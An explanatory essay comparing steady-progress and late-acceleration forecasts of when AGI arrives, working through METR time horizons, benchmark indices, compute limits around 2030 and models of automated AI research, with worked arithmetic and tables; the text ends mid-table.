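# Steady progress or late acceleration: two kinds of forecast of when AGI arrives, and what the present pace tells each

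## What it means for progress to be steady, to accelerate or to jump

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Serious forecasts of its arrival run from 2027 to the middle of the century, and forecasters also disagree about how progress will lead to it. The steady-progress view is that the present rate of improvement, if it continues, is enough to reach AGI. The late-acceleration view is that progress will speed up before AGI arrives, mainly because AI will take over the work of AI research. The missing-idea view is that AGI needs a discovery that extending present methods will not produce.

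A steady-progress forecaster and a late-acceleration forecaster can predict the same year for AGI. Suppose that at the end of 2026 both expect AGI at the end of 2030, and both accept a scale on which AI now gains 10 points a year. The steady-progress forecaster thinks AGI is 40 points away and expects gains of 10 points every year. The late-acceleration forecaster thinks it is 100 points away and expects gains of 10, 15, 25 and 50 points over the four years.

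Now suppose 2027 brings an ordinary gain of 10 points. Both forecasters predicted that, so neither has a reason to move the date. If 2028 also brings 10 points, the steady-progress forecaster has 20 points left and still says 2030. The late-acceleration forecaster expected 15 points that year and has to move the date. If the speed-up is only a year late, AGI arrives around October 2031. If no speed-up is coming, the remaining 80 points will take until the end of 2036.

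How much an ordinary year should change a late-acceleration forecast therefore depends on when the forecaster expected the speed-up to show. Some forecasters say when. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled finding reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant AI succeeding at eight-hour programming tasks half the time by that August. Progress was somewhat faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps. The expectation was specific enough for a nearly ordinary year to count against it. No number of ordinary years can count against a forecast that says only that the speed-up will come "late".

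### AGI and the milestones before it

Definitions of AGI vary, and the choice of definition moves forecast dates by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2026), lists eight related definitions and adopts one slightly looser than the definition above: systems that can perform most economically valuable work at human level or better. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The targets sound almost alike, so a good part of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions.

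Some of the remaining disagreement is about which event the forecast date refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades later, though software spreads faster than electric motors did. The forecasts relevant to the steady-progress and late-acceleration views are those of when the capability first exists.

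Many forecasters predict when AI will reach milestones short of AGI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses several such milestones. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast the Automated Coder, an AI good enough at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. By November the group was mainly forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the best human team without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also forecast Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a higher bar than AGI because it requires AI to be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

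Forecasts of nearer milestones can be checked sooner. These milestones are also narrower, which makes them easier to compare with data on coding and research. On the late-acceleration view, the automation of research matters more than AGI itself, because that is when progress is supposed to speed up. The drawback is that using several milestones causes confusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that "different people are talking about different things" and lists meanings of "timelines" that range from the development of a system with particular capabilities to the death of every human being.

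### Time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known chart of AI progress. The vertical axis is the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest took seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones was an eight-hour job of speeding up a program that tests trading strategies. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became each task's length. Each AI then made about eight attempts at every task, and the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

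*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success, *t* is the task's length, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming one half. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance is 50%, so *h* is the AI's 50% time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If an AI has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long, 24 minutes, the formula gives it a chance of about 64% on a one-hour task and 36% on a four-hour task.

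A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The even chance of success is an average across such tasks, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison is closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project well.

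Long horizons are hard to measure. By May 2026 METR was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable because its suite had too few tasks to test them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

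### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other common yardstick deals with a different problem. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks with a score, is informative for only a short while. Early models score near zero, later ones score near 100%, and in both ranges the benchmark says little about which model is better. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into one scale with a formula much like METR's:

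score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as capability grows. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The method is like comparing students who sat different exams, which works if enough of them sat more than one. Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities and difficulties together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

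The research group Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those anchors are arbitrary, so a score means nothing on its own, but a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. A change in the pace of progress should therefore appear as a change in the slope of an ECI chart. A single number can misrepresent a model's capability, since a specialised model can score low despite great skill in its own field, and developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks.

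### Steady on one scale, accelerating on another

Whether progress counts as steady depends on the scale. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons and found that the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly linearly with the capability score *C* (R² = 0.85). In their fit, the horizon equals exp(3.69*C* − 4.58), so if *C* climbs at a constant rate, the horizon multiplies by the same factor every year. At the frontier rate they measured, 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows about 7.6-fold a year and doubles roughly every four months.

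To make the arithmetic easier to follow, suppose the horizon doubles more slowly, every six months, and each doubling is worth 5 ECI points, about the ratio Epoch AI observed when it launched the index.

| Year | Time horizon | Hours gained that year | Doublings that year | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | | | 140 |
| 1 | 4 hours | 3 | 2 | 150 |
| 2 | 16 hours | 12 | 2 | 160 |
| 3 | 64 hours | 48 | 2 | 170 |

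Progress quadruples in speed every year when measured in hours but does not accelerate when measured in doublings or ECI points. The horizon is a steepening curve on an ordinary chart and a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount. METR uses a logarithmic axis for its chart, and "steady" in this debate nearly always means a constant doubling time.

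That convention is reasonable, but equal steps on a logarithmic axis need not be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rose as task length increased from 2 to 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. The horizon calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force the trend into a straight line.

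Forecasters also choose the horizontal axis. Some replace calendar time with effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a developer uses four times the computing power, and better algorithms make each unit six times as effective, effective compute grows 24-fold. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the yearly gain from algorithms is sixfold, though their range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The choice of axis matters when spending changes, because a trend that is steady per unit of effective compute will slow in calendar time if companies buy fewer chips.

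### Constant rate, acceleration and jump

Once a forecaster has fixed the scale, progress can run at a constant rate, accelerate continuously or jump. Continuous acceleration has no single moment of change, but it makes forecast dates very sensitive to assumptions. In the earlier example, with a 100-point gap and a starting pace of 10 points a year, AGI takes ten years at a constant rate, about five and a half if the pace rises by 25% each year, and just under four and a half if it rises by 50%.

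In their November update, Lifland and colleagues projected recent progress both at a constant rate and with acceleration. Extending the recent pace in a straight line put the SAR in July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. A fuller model, in which automation speeds up research, gave a median of February 2027. Acceleration explains only part of the difference, because the fuller model usually also started from a higher estimate of AI's present skill at research.

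A jump, or discontinuity, is an advance far above the past trend. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump's size by how many years of progress at the earlier pace would have produced the same gain. Computer chess had a jump of a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years appear to be rare in any technology, and AI Impacts had verified about five. AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a large jump near AGI convincing, but considered the question open.

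The size of a jump also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a single model raised the horizon in the table above from 16 hours to 64. That jump equals one year of progress if the trend is steady doubling, but four years if the trend is a straight line that rises 12 hours a year, as the horizon did in the previous year.

AI Impacts distinguishes acceleration from jumps, which people often conflate. When AI improves AI research, each step comes only a little faster than the last, so the process is not strictly a discontinuity, even if it eventually becomes fast enough to feel like one. The late-acceleration view therefore does not require a jump. Jumps fit more naturally with the missing-idea view, since a single discovery might produce a lot of progress at once, though it might equally just let progress resume at its old pace.

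### Distance, speed and change of speed

A forecaster can use charts to estimate the level AI has reached, how fast that level is rising, and whether the speed is changing. Each is harder to measure than the one before because errors accumulate. Measuring speed requires at least two readings of the level, and measuring a change in speed requires two readings of the speed.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed 24. Within weeks a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was measured at around 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end of that range is barely above the previous record, and the high end is almost three times Cotra's year-end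 guess. Cotra took the result as a sign that the forecast had been much too conservative, but a single measurement with this much uncertainty cannot establish that the pace of progress changed.

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly an acceleration would show in benchmark data. They generated artificial scores, with realistic noise, in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, and their method detected the change within two or three months. But when they simulated progress with no acceleration, the method still falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. A gradual acceleration would presumably be harder to detect than the sudden one they simulated.

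This affects the two forecasters who say 2030 to different degrees. The steady-progress date depends on speed and the distance left, while the late-acceleration date depends heavily on the change of speed, which is the hardest of the three to observe. The distance left is also hard to determine, because neither measure has a defined level for AGI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say it is unclear which time horizon corresponds even to their Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

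### The date of AGI and the speed afterwards

When AGI arrives and how fast AI improves afterwards are separate questions. Someone can expect AGI in 2045 followed by enormous change within a year, or AGI in 2029 followed by a decade of slow change. Forethought's research note *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) breaks the shift from human-driven to AI-driven progress into parts: how long the shift takes, how much faster progress is afterwards, whether it then keeps accelerating, its maximum speed, and where physical limits stop it. The shift could take months or decades, and could double the pace of progress or multiply it by a hundred. On the late-acceleration view, the two questions are linked because part of the shift happens before AGI and makes AGI arrive sooner.

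In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the idea on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a single project might go from obscurity to overwhelming capability very quickly once its AI could improve itself. Hanson replied that capability comes from many small innovations spread across many teams, so growth could speed up everywhere without one project leaving the rest behind. In the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic growth. A takeoff is slow if the world economy completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year,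 and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely, though even that would bring far faster growth than the world economy has yet seen.

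## The case that steady progress reaches AGI

A steady-progress forecaster estimates how far AI is from AGI and divides by how fast it is improving. This assumes less than other forecasts do, because it doesn't require predicting what happens once AI does most AI research, or when somebody will find a missing idea. Most of the risk is in assuming that whatever causes the improvement will last until AGI arrives.

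### Compute and algorithms

Much of the evidence for this view appears in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, last updated in October 2026. Since the deep learning era began, developers have increased the computing power behind leading models more than fourfold a year. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance tenfold every two years, or about threefold a year. Together, these gains increase effective compute about twelvefold a year. Over five years, that multiplies it by roughly 250,000, close to the increase between GPT-2, which could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, and GPT-4, which beat most high-school students at college entrance exams. 80,000 Hours thinks another increase of that size will be possible by around 2028. The algorithmic part is much less certain than the hardware part,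 as Ho and colleagues' range of estimates shows.

Performance has risen fairly steadily with compute. OpenAI trained a series of coding models with up to 100,000 times more compute than the first, and the models solved harder and harder problems as compute grew. Sarma and colleagues call AGI forecasting immature, partly because so few of its forecasts have reached their target dates, but they still think compute trends and scaling laws have real predictive value.

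Individual methods run out, or at least become less attractive. In 2024 many people thought that gains from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, were slowing. Developers then began using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, by rewarding them for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. After that they turned to agents, which use tools to carry out long chains of steps. 80,000 Hours reckons that a new source of progress has appeared every one or two years, and argues that this happens because researchers look for the next method when they see the current one fading. On this account, the straight line is a series of overlapping curves, each of which flattens. This is plausible, but it is based on only a handful of transitions and requires funding and the number of researchers to keep growing.

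### METR's seven-month doubling

The study in which Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon is the best evidence that steady progress in compute and algorithms produces steady growth in ability. Of its 170 tasks, 97 were software problems that take people between a minute and 30 hours, and seven were eight-hour problems in machine learning research. The other 66 were single steps of one to 30 seconds, added to measure models from before 2023. The researchers estimated the human times for 21 tasks themselves and took the rest from more than 800 attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours.

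Kwa and colleagues then plotted the horizons of 12 leading models against release date. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, while o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes, about 3,300 times as long. A straight line fits the logarithms of the horizons closely (R² of 0.98) and gives a doubling time of 207 days, just under seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

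The slope of that line is more trustworthy than its height. If the chosen tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, which raises the whole line but leaves its slope unchanged. Several checks support the slope. At 80% success, horizons doubled every 204 days. On messier tasks, which resemble real work more closely, AI did worse but improved at a similar rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for 2019–2025 on METR's later, revised task suite. The exception was a separate set of real software problems, where the doubling time was only about 70 days, probably in part because the people who labelled the problems underestimated how long the easy ones take.

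Kwa and colleagues extended the line to tasks of one working month, or 167 hours. They chose a month because new employees often become useful after about that long, and because an AI that could outperform most experts given a month could write large applications and make scientific discoveries. Their central date was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide that covers only noise in the measurements. Most of their uncertainty was about whether the trend would change and whether the tasks resemble ordinary jobs.

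80,000 Hours makes a similar projection from a later starting point, using the faster pace seen since 2024, with task length doubling every four months. As of September 2026, AI could do three-hour tasks at 80% reliability. At that pace, AI would do month-long tasks in 2028 and multi-year tasks a year or two later.

### Dividing the distance by the pace

All these projections use one formula:

time left = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

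The base-2 logarithm gives the number of doublings between the present horizon and the target. If the present horizon is 16 hours, the most that METR's older task suite could measure reliably, and a work year of 2,000 hours stands in for AGI, the ratio is 125, or about seven doublings (2⁷ = 128). Seven doublings take 49 months at seven months each, or 28 months at four months each. Counting from the end of 2026, AI would reach the target in January 2031 at the slower pace or April 2029 at the faster one.

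Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, extended METR's trend line to the same 2,000-hour target. Their fit to models released since 2023 gave a doubling time of 129 days. The best model in their data, from April 2026, had a horizon of 17.4 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. Newer models probably have longer horizons, so 16 hours is a cautious starting point. The table shows how the forecast changes with the target and the success rate.

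| Present horizon | Target | Doublings | Months at a 7-month doubling | Months at a 4-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | 167 hours | 3.4 | 24 | 14 |
| 16 hours (50% success) | 2,000 hours | 7.0 | 49 | 28 |
| 16 hours (50% success) | 20,000 hours | 10.3 | 72 | 41 |
| 3.1 hours (80% success) | 2,000 hours | 9.3 | 65 | 37 |

If the target is set ten times too low, reaching AGI takes another 3.3 doublings, however high the original target was. That adds 23 months at the slower pace and 13 at the faster. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) makes the same point about errors in measurement, and this tolerance for error is probably the best thing about the method. If the tests overstate AI's ability tenfold, AGI arrives at most two years later than forecast.

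The forecast is more sensitive to errors in the pace than to errors in the target. If the doubling time rises from seven months to a little over ten, the wait for a 2,000-hour horizon grows from 49 months to 72. A tenfold error in the target would add about as much. The formula also assumes that some finite horizon amounts to AGI, which is uncertain. An AI might improve quickly on benchmarks while barely improving at some parts of real jobs.

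With this formula, each year's pace directly changes the forecast date. A seven-month doubling time implies 1.7 doublings in 2027. If there is only one, the shortfall alone moves the date from January to June 2031. If the forecaster also decides that progress has slowed for good to one doubling a year, the six remaining doublings take six years and the date moves to the end of 2033. The choice between these dates depends on how much weight one year should get against the seven or so before it, but both are delays, because the forecast includes no later speed-up to make up for a slow year. A fast year brings the date forward in the same way.

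### Robin Hanson's poll

The method is older than the time horizon and has produced some very late dates. Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, had worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993. At a 2012 conference on probability in AI, he estimated that the field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in the previous 20 years, without noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Hanson concluded in *AI Progress Estimate* that, at that rate, human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps many centuries.

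Over the next five years, Hanson put the question to about 15 experts, asking each about their own subfield. The answers varied a lot. Thore Husfeldt estimated progress on explanations that humans can understand at under 0.5%, and Claire Cardie estimated progress in natural language processing at 20%. Boi Faltings said machines had passed human level 20 years earlier in constraint satisfaction, the search for solutions that meet many conditions at once.

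AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* turned the answers into dates. A field that covers 5% of the distance to human-level AI in 20 years would need 400 years to cover all of it at the same pace. If an expert gave that answer in 2012, 380 years remained then and 372 remained in 2020. The median across Hanson's experts was also 372 years, which puts human-level AI in 2392. A larger survey in 2016 asked machine learning researchers a similar question, and its 107 usable answers implied a median date of 2056. Among the eight respondents with at least 20 years in their subfield, the median was 2162.

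These dates differ so much from METR's because people measured the distance on a different scale. Suppose someone had asked Hanson's question about METR's tasks in April 2025, with a 2,000-hour horizon as the goal. Measured in hours, AI had gone from two seconds to 110 minutes in six years, which is less than 0.1% of the way, and at that rate the rest would take more than 6,000 years. Measured in doublings, it had completed about 12 out of 22, and the rest would take a little over five years. An expert who judges progress by the share of problems solved will report very little progress until near the end, even if the underlying trend is a steady exponential.

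The experts do not seem to have expected AGI to take until the 24th century. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that AI researchers who gave a date directly tended to say 30 or 40 years. One explanation she considered for the gap was that Hanson's small sample happened to cover slow subfields. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their subfield was accelerating, which a straight-line calculation ignores. Hanson's poll is therefore weak evidence for a late date. It is better evidence that believing in steady progress does not commit anyone to expecting AGI soon, because the forecast depends heavily on choosing a scale on which progress really is steady.

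### How long an unexplained trend should last

The standard objection is that exponential growth never lasts. Epidemics grow exponentially until they run short of people to infect, and then the curve of total cases bends into an S. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a University of Pennsylvania preprint from early 2026, argued that METR's data fit such a curve and that a plateau was near. The same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential trend, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *empiricists vs extrapolators*.

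The new models came at a bad time for the preprint, but they could show only that the plateau had not yet arrived. The early part of an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. In the usual logistic version, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. Suppose AI has a hard ceiling at a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. At 16 hours it has reached about a tenth of the ceiling, so growth is about a tenth slower than at the start, and a seven-month doubling time has become 7.7 months. Kwa and colleagues' margin of error on the doubling time is nearly twice as large as that change. The horizon data therefore cannot rule out a ceiling well short of a work year or show where one is.

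So a forecaster needs some other way to judge how long the trend will last. In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander proposed one in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, or sigmoid, but he thinks it is a mistake to assume that the bend must come now. For years the United Nations predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and they kept falling. Energy forecasters made the same mistake about the growth of solar power.

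For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander suggests Lindy's Law, by which a process should be expected to continue for about as long as it has lasted already. An observer who arrives at a random moment is unlikely to have arrived just before the end. In the simplest version, if a trend has lasted *t* years, the chance that it lasts at least *s* more is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

Alexander dates the AI trend to 2019, so *t* is seven. The chance that the trend lasts at least another seven years is 7/14, or 50%, and the chance that it lasts less than another two is 2/9, or 22%. In the earlier example, the formula gives a 63% chance that the seven-month trend lasts the required 49 months.

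The faster trend, a four-month doubling, needs only 28 months to reach a 2,000-hour horizon. But if that pace began in 2024, it is only about three years old, so under the rule its chance of lasting another 28 months is 56%. If it failed, progress might return to a seven-month doubling, which would delay the 2,000-hour horizon but would not be a plateau.

Few technologies improve for ever, and Alexander's examples partly reflect selection, because a list of failed predictions that a trend would flatten leaves out the predictions that came true. Alexander does give one example of a trend that flattened, the airspeed record. It rose through several generations of engines, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets, and stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. This resembles the 80,000 Hours account of AI, in which new methods replace old ones as long as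 investment continues.

Alexander offers Lindy's Law only as a default for people who know nothing about the process, and says that understanding the process is better. People do know something about the process behind AI progress. The trend depends on chips, electricity, money and researchers, and there are estimates of when each will run short.

### The limit on inputs around 2030

Chips may run short first. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes all the leading AI chips, and AI already uses about half of its most advanced capacity, so that share can double only once more. After that, growth requires new factories, which need lithography machines that only ASML makes. 80,000 Hours thinks ASML might be able to support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. If chips also improve by 30% a year, the computing power available for AI would grow by about 50% a year, compared with tripling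 each year now.

Other inputs have limits too. Another hundredfold increase in training compute after 2028 would cost trillions of dollars. AI chips may use 4% of US electricity by 2028, so a further tenfold increase would take 40%. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and at that rate it would have 300,000 by the early 2030s. 80,000 Hours expects the research workforce to keep growing easily until the end of the decade and more slowly after that. It estimates that if growth in both computing power and staff slows sharply, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

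Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in compute would do to the time horizon. In their model the horizon depends on effective compute, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. In the long run this gives

*g*(horizon) = γ × [*g*(training compute) + (λ/β) × *g*(experimental compute)]

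where *g* is a growth rate. γ is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more effective compute. The ratio λ/β compares how much experiments help with how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth is proportional to it, and halving the growth of compute halves the pace of progress.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same algorithms throughout. The horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top. They call this consistent with their model but not decisive. When they used OpenAI's projections of its spending, the model predicted that AI would reach 50% success on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% success, the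 delay was seven years. Those dates are based on the 2019–2025 trend, which AI has since outpaced, so the proportional relationship is now more useful than the dates.

This changes the earlier example considerably. If growth in compute falls from threefold to 1.5-fold a year at the end of 2029, the growth rate on a logarithmic scale falls to 37% of its former level. A seven-month doubling time then becomes 19 months, and a four-month one becomes 11.

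| Doubling time until 2029 | Target | Date if the trend continues | Date if compute slows after 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2,000 hours | April 2029 | April 2029 |
| 4 months | 20,000 hours | mid-2030 | early 2031 |
| 7 months | 2,000 hours | January 2031 | late 2032 |
| 7 months | 20,000 hours | end of 2032 | early 2038 |

At the faster pace, AI reaches the nearer target before the slowdown, and the slowdown delays the farther one by less than a year. At the slower pace, the slowdown adds almost two years to the nearer target and five to the farther one. A tenfold error adds at most two years while inputs keep growing at present rates, but after the slowdown it adds more than five years at the slower pace.

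The deadline also affects how a forecaster should spread probability across years. The hazard rate, meaning the chance per year that AGI arrives if it has not arrived yet, should be highest while inputs are growing fastest and fall afterwards. 80,000 Hours places the turning point between 2028 and 2032. Its very rough estimates are a 40% chance that AI with transformative effects arrives in the next few years, a 30% chance that it comes later but before 2036, and a 30% chance of everything else. It admits these numbers can move by 25 points depending on the day.

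None of these limits is fixed. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times as much for it. TSMC spent only $150 billion on factories and equipment over the past five years, and an industry with trillions in revenue could pay for far more. Shortages of researchers are harder to solve with money, but AI might do some of the research. If it did just enough to make up for slower growth in researchers and chips, the trend would stay straight into the 2030s, even though AI was speeding up research.

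## The case that automated AI research speeds progress up late

Late-acceleration forecasters expect that once AI does nearly all AI research, progress will be several times faster than human researchers could make it, far more than offsetting slower growth in chips and staff. Until that point is close, the charts should look much as a steady-progress forecaster would expect.

### How better AI produces more research

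The argument starts with a feedback loop in AI research. Researchers use AI to write code, design experiments and generate training data, which helps them find better algorithms. A model built with those algorithms is better at research or needs less computing power to run, so the same computers can do more research, which leads to further improvements. All of this can happen in software (everything about an AI system except its chips), so each cycle can be quick. Forethought puts the main delay at about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model. By comparison, getting a new chip design into production takes many months, and building a chip factory takes years.

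Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, considered what would happen once AI could do every task in AI research. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so in early 2025 the computers that had trained a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Eth and Davidson expected this to rise to many millions within a few years. According to Forethought, leading companies had only a few hundred people doing this kind of research in early 2025.

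The first AI systems to do AI research may be slow, though. If an AI needs thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson roughly estimated that software efficiency might go from doubling every six months to doubling every month or two. Forethought found estimates of the initial speed-up ranging from twofold to twentyfold, all very speculative.

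### Why the effect comes late

AI already does part of this work. Progress has not multiplied in speed because the tasks that AI cannot do hold up the rest. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI does a fraction *f* of it instantly. People still spend 100 × (1 − *f*) hours on the remainder, so

maximum speed-up = 1/(1 − *f*)

The table shows what this implies if AI takes over another ten percentage points of the work every year.

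| Years elapsed | Share of research AI does | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.25 |
| 5 | 50% | 2 |
| 9 | 90% | 10 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 100 |

Research at most doubles in speed over the first five years, but it could become ten times faster in the last eleven months. Automation advances at the same rate throughout, so the late surge comes entirely from the shrinking share of tasks not yet automated. Eth and Davidson make the same point about staff. When AI does 95% of the tasks, all the human researchers can work on the last 5%, which then get 20 times as much effort as before.

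Real speed-ups should fall short of these ceilings because AI labour is neither instant nor free. The formula also treats every task as indispensable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* allows extra work on one task to partly make up for too little on another. Under its central assumption, the ceiling at 50% automation is about sixfold instead of twofold, though reaching it would take unlimited AI labour.

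The same paper estimates that each doubling of the time horizon on METR's chart lets AI do about 60% of the research work that still needed people. If people were doing half the work, three doublings would cut their share to 20%, then 8%, then 3%, and the maximum speed-up would rise from 2 times to 5, then 12, then 31. Steady doubling could therefore eventually speed up progress enough to bend the chart's straight line upward. However, the 60% estimate is based on the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test suite, and research at an AI company probably includes more long, vague work than those tasks do.

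Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model includes gradual automation in its forecast of AGI. As developers train AI with more effective compute, it can do more tasks, including some of the research that produces better chips and algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all of the world's cognitive work would take 10,000 times more effective compute than AI able to do 20% of it. At the twelvefold yearly growth that 80,000 Hours reports, that increase would take 3.7 years. In Davidson's simulations, automation shortened the time between these two levels by a factor of about 2.5, and the same factor would cut the 3.7 years to about 1.5. Davidson also guessed that automating 20% of AI research would speed it up about 1.3-fold, and automating 40% about 1.8-fold, close to what the simple formula gives.

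### Whether the loop keeps accelerating

Once AI does all the research, human researchers no longer limit the pace of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that the intelligence explosion Good predicted might still not follow, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Eth and Davidson use an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month to show how progress could slow down or speed up. Two papers double AI's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two AIs. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after it 18, those doublings take 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes 1.5 months and the third a little over one. The doublings then shorten so quickly that, in theory, an unlimited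 number fit into eight months.

Economists describe the same contest with a growth model:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*A* is the level of software and *L* is research labour. The exponent λ sets how much extra labour helps, and is usually at most 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate.

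While people do the research, *L* depends on hiring. When AI does it on a fixed stock of computers, *L* rises in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as much labour. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), and each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore speeds up if the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β, are greater than 1, and slows down if they are less than 1.

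The next table sets β to 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes two months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First three doublings | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.3 months | 12 months |
| 1.0 | 1 | 6 months | 20 months |
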